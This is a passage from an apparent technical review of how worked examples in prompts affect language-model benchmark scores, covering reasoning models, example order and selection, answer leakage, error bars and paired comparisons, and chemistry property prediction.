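Examples can therefore lead the model into worse reasoning, and they can also pull its final answer towards the example's answer even when its reasoning was sound.

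The answer stage can be protected by removing the examples before it begins. In this two-step procedure, the model writes its chain of thought with the examples in the prompt. The tester then cuts the text at the end of the reasoning, deletes the examples, and has the model answer from the question and the chain alone:

p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z)

The second factor is now the same as in a zero-shot test. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model writes a sound chain for 60% of questions without examples and 52% with them. After a sound chain, it answers correctly 95% of the time without examples and 90% with them. After an unsound chain, it is always wrong.

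| Procedure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.60 × 0.95 | 57.0% |
| Few-shot | 0.52 × 0.90 | 46.8% |
| Two-step | 0.52 × 0.95 | 49.4% |

Wang and colleagues tried the two-step procedure with one example on the smallest Qwen3 model and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Both did better than with an ordinary 1-shot prompt, but neither matched its zero-shot score. The remaining loss must come from the chain of thought, the only part that still depended on the example.

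### Turning an example into a hint

Wang and colleagues therefore developed Insight-to-Solve, a method in which the model first lists the similarities and differences between the example's question and the new one. It then uses this list to work out which techniques in the example's solution might carry over. Finally, it solves the new question with those notes in the prompt but without the example.

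With this method, all the models they tested scored above their zero-shot results. On AIME 2025, GPT-4.1, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, rose from 34% to 48%. However, Insight-to-Solve makes the model go over the question three times, so a fair comparison also gives the zero-shot model three attempts. Wang and colleagues included this comparison for the open models, using the most common of three zero-shot answers. On GPQA Diamond the two methods came out almost level:

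| Model | Zero-shot, one attempt | Zero-shot, majority of three | Insight-to-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 51.3% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 39.0% | 40.1% | 40.3% |

The largest difference between the last two columns is 0.2 points, which is less than half a question. On AIME 2025 the difference is 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is less than one problem. A longer version of the method, in which the model repeatedly revises its chain of thought, did better and reached 63.0% on GPQA Diamond with the 14-billion-parameter model. But its published scores come from the best of three revision rounds. The best round differs between models and benchmarks, so a user would not know in advance when to stop. Wang and colleagues have shown that an example can be made harmless on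 science questions, but there is little sign that it helps.

### Shorter reasoning after a longer prompt

Worked examples also make the prompt longer, and reasoning models tend to reason less after a long prompt. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) measured this on five models by adding text unrelated to the question. None of the prompts presented this text as a worked example.

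In one condition, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, came before the question. In another, the question came second in a conversation, after an unrelated problem. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond and, in brackets, the average number of reasoning tokens to the nearest hundred.

| Model | Question alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
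| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% (12,900) | 89.6% (10,900) | 88.7% (3,300) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,400) | 82.1% (6,900) | 83.8% (4,700) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% (3,600) | 82.6% (2,000) | 78.5% (1,400) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% (11,100) | 78.0% (7,600) | 73.2% (4,700) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,800) | 57.6% (3,700) | 72.5% (4,500) |

Every model reasoned less in both conditions, but the effect on accuracy varied widely. After the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b answered about 41 fewer questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Flash's score did not drop. After an unrelated problem, Gemini 3 Flash answered only about two fewer correctly, even though its reasoning shrank by 74%. Each score is an average of two runs, so the small drops for Qwen3.5-27B are close to the normal variation between runs.

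When a prompt contains irrelevant text, models mostly cut the checking they do after reaching a first answer. Rodionov and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 500 competition mathematics problems. Irrelevant text reduced the average length of reasoning before the first candidate answer from 797 tokens to 698, and it shortened the reasoning after that point by 36%. The researchers then removed the last 64 tokens from nearly complete chains of reasoning and had the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the question, and in 46% of cases when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" about half as often.

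Many reasoning models acquire these habits through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an earlier version of the model, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought and used "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model that depends on checking its steps can lose more accuracy when it checks less. Rodionov and colleagues found that after a long irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's chains of thought were 53% shorter with reasoning mode on, while its replies were only 19% shorter with reasoning mode off.

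Prompting gpt-oss-120b to be as thorough as possible made it write somewhat more, but its reasoning on olympiad mathematics problems was still 51% shorter after the Shakespeare text than without it.

Removing the extra text helped some models, as removing examples did for Wang and colleagues. In the Shakespeare experiment, researchers added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." to the reasoning chains that Gemma 4 had written for olympiad problems after that text. With the text still in the prompt, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With it removed, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% that Gemma 4 scored without ever seeing the text. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, from 67.8% to 69.3%, compared with 74.5% when given only the question.

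Worked examples plausibly shorten reasoning in the same way. Rodionov and colleagues found that the loss fell mainly on medium and hard problems, which would fit the results of Wang and colleagues, who saw larger losses on AIME than on GPQA Diamond. In a further test, Rodionov and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, and two models reasoned about as little and lost about as much accuracy as before. However, the lemmas were not chosen to help with the particular problem, and the researchers leave open whether directly useful text has the same effect.

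Shorter reasoning cannot explain the whole loss either. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on data that included irrelevant text, and it learned to keep its reasoning at nearly full length. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt still lowered its accuracy on competition mathematics from 96.1% to 93.8%. Yandex had more success with a similar approach on factual questions. Irrelevant documents had lowered its model's score by 30 to 40% of its original value, and training on questions surrounded by such documents reduced that loss to 10%.

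### One model before and after reasoning training

Differences between models are hard to interpret because they differ in size, data and training all at once. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* avoids much of this problem by testing one model at two points. Yandex ended the training of its base model with a separate stage on 280 billion tokens of reasoning and tool use, and measured performance just before and just after. One test was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the scores below are the share that the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

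| Stage | No example | One worked example | Effect of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 37.1% | 63.1% | +26.0 points |
| After reasoning training | 80.9% | 69.0% | −11.9 points |

Before the reasoning stage, the model seldom wrote a good chain of thought without an example to imitate. Afterwards it did so unaided, and the example hindered it. Yandex found a similar split between easier and harder problems. Examples with longer reasoning generally raised base models' scores on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. On harder problems, an example can limit how long a model reasons, so Yandex gives no examples for those and leaves the length of the response to the model.

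Other base models responded differently on the same programming benchmark, this time with a single attempt per problem:

| Base model | No example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (after reasoning training) | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 34.7% | 50.4% |

Yandex used different sampling settings for the two columns, which may explain part of each difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another base model, scored close to zero on all the reasoning problems without examples, and Yandex left it out of the zero-shot comparison. Nemotron scores far below Qwen3.5 with zero-shot prompts but matches it when given one example.

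The result fits the pattern in school mathematics, where a worked example helps when it supplies a way of reasoning that the model does not yet use by itself. But it comes from a base model doing programming tasks, so it may not hold for finished reasoning models answering scientific questions.

### Physics problems on which R1 gained

R1 had extensive reasoning training, so by this account examples should hurt it, and DeepSeek reported that they do. *Symbolic or Numerical?* (Dan, Cai and Wang, 2025) found the opposite in physics. The study used 193 textbook problems from SciBench, a benchmark of scientific calculations (71 in fundamental physics, 66 in thermodynamics and 56 in classical dynamics). An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. Each few-shot prompt contained three solved problems from the same field, and every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.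 The scores are averages over the three fields.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.4% | 63.9% |
| R1-distilled LLaMA, 70 billion parameters | 62.8% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | 59.5% | 37.1% |

Dan and colleagues probably swapped R1's few-shot scores for classical dynamics and thermodynamics in their table. They report that R1 gained most in dynamics, where its score rose from 62.5% to 84.8%, and that examples did little for thermodynamics. But each score must correspond to a whole number of problems, and no number out of the 56 dynamics problems gives 84.8%, while 56 out of the 66 thermodynamics problems does. Likewise, the reported thermodynamics score of 66.1% matches no whole number out of 66, but it matches 37 out of 56. The rows for DeepSeek-V3 and the LLaMA model show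 the same pattern.

| Field | R1, no examples | R1, three examples, as published | R1, three examples, with the two scores exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | 88.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Thermodynamics | 76.5% | 66.1% | 84.8% |
| Classical dynamics | 62.5% | 84.8% | 66.1% |

With the scores swapped, R1 gained about 8 points in thermodynamics and 4 in each of the other fields, which in dynamics amounts to two problems. The averages stay the same, so R1 still did better with examples overall, but the claim that examples help in dynamics and fail in thermodynamics no longer holds. R1's zero-shot score of 76.5% in thermodynamics also doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 66, so some problems may be missing from that run.

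With examples, R1 gained about ten problems overall out of 193, with one attempt at each. That casts doubt on the word "consistently" in DeepSeek's warning, but it is too small a gain to show that R1 generally benefits from examples in physics. DeepSeek-V3 lost far more, 43 problems. A loss that large in a capable model could come from the grading, for instance if the examples changed the form of its replies so that the program could no longer find the answer, the reverse of what happened on GSM8K. Dan and colleagues also counted types of error, but these counts do not explain the scores. By their count, the distilled LLaMA model made fewer errors of logic and of assumption with examples, yet its score fell.

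The kind of example may also matter. Dan and colleagues used the same three solutions from the benchmark for every question in a field, so the examples matched the questions in style and subject. Wang and colleagues used long solutions written by R1 and chose different ones for each question. A textbook solution shows which assumptions and constants the problem-setter expects, and it takes up little room in the prompt. This might explain why R1 gained, but not why its distilled versions lost. Neither study compared the two kinds of example on the same questions.

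### Three examples or ten thousand

Examples can also make almost no difference. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, and asked which method would score higher on a benchmark. The answers came from published leaderboards in natural language processing. Models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so each of the 869 test pairs appeared in both orders. A pair counted as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

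They tested GPT-5, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, with and without three solved pairs in the prompt, at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.7% | 57.9% |
| Medium | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| High | 61.1% | 60.4% |

The largest change was six pairs out of 869. Fine-tuning had a much greater effect, raising the score of an open model with 8 billion parameters from 20% to 77.1% after training on about ten thousand labelled pairs. Mule and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt cannot replace this training, but their test supports a narrower conclusion because GPT-5 saw only three examples, the same three for every pair. Three pairs can show the format and the kind of comparison, which the instruction already made clear, but they contain very little information about which research methods tend to work.

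The knowledge the small model gained was also fairly specific. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, it scored 45.7%, while GPT-5 at high effort scored 46.0% without any examples.

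## How the choice of examples changes a score

The research-forecasting test gave GPT-5 the same three solved pairs before every question. For some models, changing which pairs are shown, how many, or their order affects the score more than switching from zero-shot to few-shot testing does.

### Order and labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four example film reviews with their labels, then asked it to label other reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried every order of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

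They traced the instability to three biases. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that appeared often in the prompt. On factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although this was correct for only 24.7% of the questions. It also favoured answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Finally, it preferred words common in its training text. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

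Because of these biases, one example can be worse than none. On the 14-topic task, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because GPT-3 often repeated the topic of that example. The example answers in the 3-shot solubility prompt shown earlier are B, A and D, so a model with these biases would lean towards D, although the right answer is C.

Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the test review with "N/A", which gives no reason to prefer either label. With one such prompt, the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. To correct for the bias, they divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a review gets 55% for positive and 45% for negative. The corrected values are 0.55 ÷ 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 ÷ 0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes from positive to negative. The correction raised accuracy by up to 30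 points.

An order of examples that works well for one model may work badly for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found an order of four film reviews that scored 88.7% on one version of GPT-2 and 51.6% on a smaller version. When they ranked all 24 orders by score, the rankings for a small and a large GPT-3 model had a correlation of only 0.05. Larger models were less sensitive to order only on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of scores across prompts was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

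Newer models' scores vary less with the choice and order of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Each model answered the same 500 questions with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The average standard deviation was 2.25 points between sets and 1.97 between orders. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten prompts typically differ by about 6 points, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. GPT-5 nano was no steadier than much smaller models, at 1.98 points between sets and 2.34 between orders. Some of that variation may be ordinary differences between runs, which the two measures do not separate out. Li and colleagues did not test the largest models.

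### How many examples

In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues argued for many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds of examples. They tested only an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is no longer available. Honda, Murakami and Zhang repeated the tests with newer models in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025). For the test on GPQA Diamond, their examples were the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, each with model-written reasoning.

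| Benchmark | 8 examples | All examples (400, or 250 for GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 57.1% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 86.3% | 82.3% |

These scores are for the next version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged over three runs. The difference on GPQA Diamond is less than one question. GPT-4.1 did not improve with more examples either, and it broke the required answer format more often with long prompts. Honda and colleagues suggest that the models already contain the scientific knowledge these benchmarks test, so a few examples are enough to elicit it. The comparison starts at eight examples, so it does not show whether eight are better than none.

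More examples do help when the task is new to the model. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on arithmetic with invented rules, which they had to work out from the examples. Without examples, scores were around 20%. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while two small Qwen models learned nothing even from 512. Stating the rule helped Qwen2.5 72B more than any number of examples did. It scored 81.7% with the rule and no examples, compared with 51.3% with 512 examples. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on unfamiliar algebra tasks, Gemini 2.0 models levelled off at about 10 examples and mostly got worse beyond 50.

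No single number of examples suits every model. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models on SciTail, where the task is to decide whether one science sentence follows from another. It reports settings from 2 examples for Mistral to 15 for Llama 3.2. Somani's unfinished notes on evaluation (2024) list a developer that used 11 examples for GSM8K instead of the usual eight. Somani recommends testing large models with no examples, or two at most, and small ones with the usual number.

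### Similar examples

Instead of using the same examples for every question, a tester can pick examples that resemble each one. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, introduced a simple way to do this:

1. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, processes every solved question in a pool. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
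2. The same encoder processes the test question.
3. A program computes the distance between the test question's list and each list in the pool.
4. The program puts the nearest solved questions, with their answers, into the prompt before the test question.

On 100 general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the ten nearest examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest. On film reviews, the score was 92.0% with retrieved examples and averaged 88.0% with random ones.

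Retrieval alone can also account for most of a score. Liu and colleagues left GPT-3 out and predicted the most common label among the nearest reviews. This was no better than guessing with a general-purpose encoder, but it scored 92.5% with an encoder trained on film reviews. GPT-3 scored 93.4% with the same examples. Evaluations that use retrieved examples should therefore also report the score from the nearest neighbours alone.

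The same applies in chemistry, where programs compare molecules by structure. *MolE-RAG* (2026) converts each molecule into a fingerprint, a list of its structural features. It then computes the Tanimoto similarity, the number of features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If two molecules have 20 and 25 features and share 15, their similarity is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. The labelled molecules with the highest similarity become the examples. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested how well similar molecules predict a property without a language model. Averaging the values of the five nearest molecules, weighted by similarity, gave predictions with a correlation of 0.81 with the true values on a solubility dataset, but only 0.49 on a dataset of lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat).

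Examples that share a topic with the question may need a different calculation. *GRAD* (Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the total cost of a lunch with one sandwich for $40 and another for "thrice as much". A retrieval program chose two example problems about restaurant bills, one involving half-price meals and the other a comparison of two diners' bills. The model then divided by three instead of multiplying, and answered $53.33 instead of $160. It answered correctly when the examples were about buying one item and another at three times the price. This is a single case, which the researchers chose to illustrate their own method.

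Irrelevant detail in correct examples can also lower scores. Qiu and colleagues added unneeded numbers to solved word problems, such as the weight of marbles in a question that asks only how many there are. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell, most of all for small models and hard tasks.

The gains from retrieval are modest for a stronger model. Honda and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on eight reasoning tasks, such as sorting words and judging cause and effect. It scored 87.1% with eight random examples, 89.1% with eight chosen by an encoder, and 86.9% with eight chosen by matching words. With all 100 or 150 available examples, it scored 91.0%. But they had selected these tasks because the full set beat eight examples in a trial run, which favours the full set in this comparison.

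### When an example gives away the answer

The solved question closest to a test question may be the same question reworded. Suppose the pool for the naphthalene question contains this example: "Which of these is least soluble in water at room temperature? (A) benzoic acid (B) naphthalene (C) aniline (D) phenol. Answer: B." A model that reads it can find the right compound without knowing any chemistry. Even a model that knows the chemistry can get the question wrong by copying the letter B, because naphthalene is option C in the test.

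If a test question is also in a pool of 250 examples, a tester who draws five at random has a 2% chance of including it in the prompt. Retrieval, which picks the examples most similar to the test question, will include it almost every time. This leaks the answer through the prompt rather than the training data, so it can happen even with a question written after the model's knowledge cutoff.

Models often copy the label when the test question itself appears among the examples. In *Z-ICL* (2022), Lyu, Min and colleagues tested this with customer reviews, sometimes giving the copied review the wrong label. Of the two open models they tested, GPT-J repeated a correct label 91% of the time and a wrong one 74% of the time, while GPT-NeoX did so 94% and 82% of the time. In a similar experiment, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that one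 copy of the question was not enough for perfect accuracy but four copies were, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

Min and colleagues found that random labels do little harm, but they drew their examples at random. Lyu and colleagues found that random labels did much more harm when the examples were the nearest neighbours of the test question, because models tend to copy the labels of similar examples.

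Duplicates are common in pooled data. Gabouj and colleagues started with about 9,700 school mathematics problems that others had merged from several datasets. Deleting repeated questions left 8,081, so about one in six was a copy. If they had split the data before deleting the repeats, many test questions would have had a copy in the retrieval pool. Their filter removed only questions made up of the same words, so it would miss a paraphrase or a change from 25 °C to 298 K.

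The 198 GPQA Diamond questions are also part of the full GPQA set of 448. A tester who retrieves examples for a Diamond question from the full set would give the model that question together with its answer. Honda and colleagues avoided this by drawing examples only from the other 250 questions.

A tester can check for leaks by reporting scores at different levels of overlap between the test and training text. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) did this for a model that looks up related passages while it writes. The model benefited more than ordinary models from test passages that overlapped with its training text, because it could copy them. It still outperformed ordinary models on passages that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with that text, so copying did not explain the whole gain.

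### The score as a random quantity

Suppose a tester picks a set of examples at random and measures accuracy on n questions. Another tester with other examples and other questions would get a different score. If p is the average accuracy and σ_D is the standard deviation of accuracy between sets of examples, then:

variance of the score ≈ σ_D² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is the usual variance for n independent answers that are either right or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating benchmark questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions and publishing the standard error with every score. The first term does not contain n, so a longer test cannot reduce it, but averaging over m sets of examples reduces it by dividing σ_D² by m.

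Take a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, and a model with 80% accuracy. The standard error from the questions alone is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

If σ_D is 2 points, the total standard error is √(2.8² + 2²), or about 3.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends nearly 7 points on either side of the score. Averaging over five sets of examples reduces the standard error to 3.0 points. More sets would reduce it only slightly because most of the remaining error comes from the questions.

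The 2 points for σ_D is an assumption, but it is close to the 2.25 points that Li and colleagues measured. Their figure is probably slightly too high for this purpose because they used one fixed set of 500 questions, on which two equally good sets of examples can score differently by helping with different questions.

A tester who tries several sets of examples and reports only the best score overstates the model's performance. If scores from randomly chosen sets are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

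| Sets of examples tried | Average excess of the best set, in standard deviations | With σ_D = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

With ten sets, the excess is about six questions out of 198. The actual excess would be larger, because luck also makes the ten scores differ when there are so few questions. The part due to luck disappears on new questions. The rest is a real advantage of the chosen set of examples, but finding it required labelled questions that a user may not have.

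### True few-shot learning

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call a method true few-shot learning only if the tester makes every choice, including the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples, using the few examples alone. If the tester also compares prompts on a large labelled set, the paper calls the method tuned few-shot learning and argues that it is not few-shot. A tester who uses 250 labelled questions to choose a 5-shot prompt has used 255 in total, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on all 255.

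By this definition, much published work is tuned. Brown and colleagues chose the number of demonstrations for GPT-3 on a development set, and *MolE-RAG* uses labelled validation molecules to choose the fingerprint type. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders and found that about 250 labelled questions were enough to identify a near-optimal one. The best order for GSM8K did no better than a random order on MATH, so each new task would need its own labelled questions.

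Perez and colleagues measured how much results are inflated when a prompt's wording is chosen using a separate set of held-out answers. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of facts, such as people's birthplaces, with five examples and about 12 candidate wordings for each kind. To choose a wording using only the five examples, they hid one, prompted the model with the other four, and checked how well it predicted the hidden answer. They repeated this for each example and kept the wording with the best result. Its accuracy was 5 to 7 points below that of the wording chosen with the separate answers. For the largest GPT-3, the five-example method found the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for a random pick. For most model sizes, it beat the average wording only about 56% of the time.

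Lu and colleagues found a way to choose an order for the examples without extra labels. The model writes new film reviews, and the researchers discard any labels it attaches to them. The model then classifies these reviews with each order of the examples in the prompt. A bad order usually makes it give almost every review the same label, so the researchers keep the orders that produce the most even mix. This raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model from 74.5% to 84.8%, while the best orders reached 88.9%. The method relies on the true labels being roughly balanced, which is the case for most benchmarks but may not be in a laboratory where, say, only one compound in a hundred is active.

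### Comparing zero-shot and few-shot runs in pairs

Zero-shot and few-shot runs usually cover the same questions, and a comparison should use this overlap. In a made-up example with 198 questions, the zero-shot prompt gets 158 right and the few-shot prompt gets 168, a difference of 5.1 percentage points.

| | Few-shot right | Few-shot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot right | 154 | 4 |
| Zero-shot wrong | 14 | 26 |

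Treating the two scores as separate tests gives standard errors of 2.9 and 2.5 points, and 3.8 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to +12.5 points, so the examples might have lowered the score. But this calculation counts variation in question difficulty as noise in both scores, even though both prompts were tested on the same questions. The 154 questions answered correctly with both prompts and the 26 answered incorrectly with both do not favour either prompt.

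A paired comparison takes the difference on each question, which is 1, 0 or −1, and computes the standard error of the average difference:

√[(14 + 4)/198 − (10/198)²] ÷ √198 = 0.021, or 2.1 points

The interval now runs from 0.9 to 9.2 points, so this set of examples probably helped. Miller recommends paired comparisons because they require nothing extra, and they add more precision the more the same questions are hard in both runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which pairing made a comparison several times more powerful. It also cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

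Pairing removes the noise from question difficulty but not from the choice of examples, so the result above holds only for one set of examples. To claim that few-shot prompts in general help this model, the tester must add σ_D back in, which gives √(2.1² + 2²), or 2.9 points. The interval then includes zero again. The remedy is to run several sets of examples on the same questions.

The more comparisons a tester makes between zero-shot, 1-shot, 3-shot, 5-shot and 8-shot prompts, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models. On 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the rankings of six open models held up only when the analysis both used pairing and corrected for the number of comparisons.

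### The wording of a zero-shot prompt

Zero-shot tests avoid σ_D, but someone still has to choose the wording. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all 198 GPQA Diamond questions in four zero-shot wordings, and ran each question 100 times per wording. The baseline prompt specified an answer format, the second omitted it, and the other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

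Politeness sometimes changed accuracy on single questions by a large amount. GPT-4o scored 61 points higher on one question with one of these two openings, and 63 points higher on a different question with the other opening. With 100 runs each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 20 points. Over all 198 questions the effects nearly cancelled out, and the only significant difference between the two openings was 6.6 points, for GPT-4o mini on one of three scoring standards.

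The scoring standard mattered more than politeness. With the baseline prompt, GPT-4o scored about 47% when a question counted as correct if most of its 100 runs were right, 36% when at least 90 had to be right, and 30% when all 100 did. Meincke and colleagues note that the last figure is hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing. But that comparison only suits a guesser who repeats the same answer to a question in every run, since one who guessed anew each time would almost never be right 100 times in a row.

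Leaving out the line about the answer format lowered the share of questions answered correctly in every run by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly in most runs hardly changed. Running each question only once would not show this loss of consistency.

A second study, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, using 25 runs per question. Asking for reasoning raised the average score by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores changed much less for reasoning models, with o3-mini gaining 2.9 points, o4-mini gaining 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 3.3. A tester who ran each prompt only once on 198 questions could not reliably tell changes this small from chance.

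## Predicting chemical properties from no, few and many examples

Chemistry is a good field for testing how many examples a model needs because measurements of one property across many molecules, unlike exam questions, follow the same underlying rule. Laboratories often have dozens of measurements but seldom thousands. In *Predicting corrosion inhibition efficiencies of small organic molecules using data-driven techniques*, Li, Vaghefinazari and colleagues worked with 58 molecules, each tested for its effect on the corrosion of a magnesium alloy. In *Large language models predicting the corrosion inhibition efficiency of magnesium dissolution modulators*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2025) put a small corrosion dataset into a prompt and found that language models predicted the outcomes better than simple neural networks trained on the same number of samples.

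### A molecule as a line of text

Most studies write molecules in SMILES, a notation that turns a structure into a string of characters. Phenol is Oc1ccccc1, where the capital O is the oxygen atom, the six lowercase c's are the carbon atoms of an aromatic ring, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. The notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms. Benzoic acid is OC(=O)c1ccccc1, where the parentheses contain a side branch and "=" marks a double bond. Naphthalene, with its two fused rings, is c1ccc2ccccc2c1.

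The model reads such a string and returns a number. For solubility, the number is usually the base-10 logarithm of the moles that dissolve in a litre. Naphthalene's solubility is 30 milligrams, or 0.00023 moles, per litre, so the right answer is about −3.6. An error of 1 means the predicted solubility is wrong by a factor of ten. Each example in the prompt is another molecule with its measured value.

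SMILES may not be the best notation for giving molecules to a language model. *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs* (Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) compared five notations on GPT-4o and three other models. The models did better with systematic chemical names and with InChI, another text code for molecules, both with and without examples.

### Sixty examples against none

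*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, by the same group as the corrosion study, tested three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The models predicted the solubility and lipophilicity of organic compounds, and the atomisation energy of small molecules (the energy that binds their atoms together, which was computed rather than measured). Each prompt contained 0, 60 or 1,000 examples. The score was the correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.

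Without examples, the median correlation was 0.78 for solubility, 0.39 for lipophilicity and 0.01 for atomisation energy. Sixty examples gave a lower correlation than none in 19 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, with an average change of −0.04. A thousand examples beat sixty in 21 of 27, by 0.11 on average. Whether a thousand beat none depended on the property:

| Property | Models that did better with 1,000 examples than with none | Average change in correlation |
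|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 7 of 9 | +0.01 |
| Lipophilicity | 2 of 9 | −0.07 |
| Atomisation energy | 8 of 9 | +0.29 |

The study attributes the dip at sixty examples to a conflict between the model's prior knowledge and the examples, which are too few to override its wrong assumptions. If sixty examples made no difference, a result of 19 or more out of 27 would occur only 2.6% of the time.

That calculation treats the 27 results as independent, but all nine models used the same split of the data, so one unlucky set of 60 molecules could have lowered many scores at once. The group later saw something similar in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026), where all seven models made larger errors on an antiviral dataset with 60 examples than with 30. When they drew the examples two more times, no model did worse with 60.

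The zero-shot and sixty-example tests differed in more than the number of examples. The zero-shot prompt named the dataset and requested only a number, and it was tested on 1,000 molecules. The sixty-example prompt instructed the model to find similar molecules and average their values, and it was tested on 150. Following that instruction can make a model less accurate if it has already learned a lot about solubility. In a side experiment, models reproduced well-known boiling points much less often when instructed to average.

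Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, asked for only a number in every prompt and saw no such dip. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 predict car prices, insurance costs and university admissions. Predictions were generally better with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt than with none, and better still when the prompt gave the features' real names.

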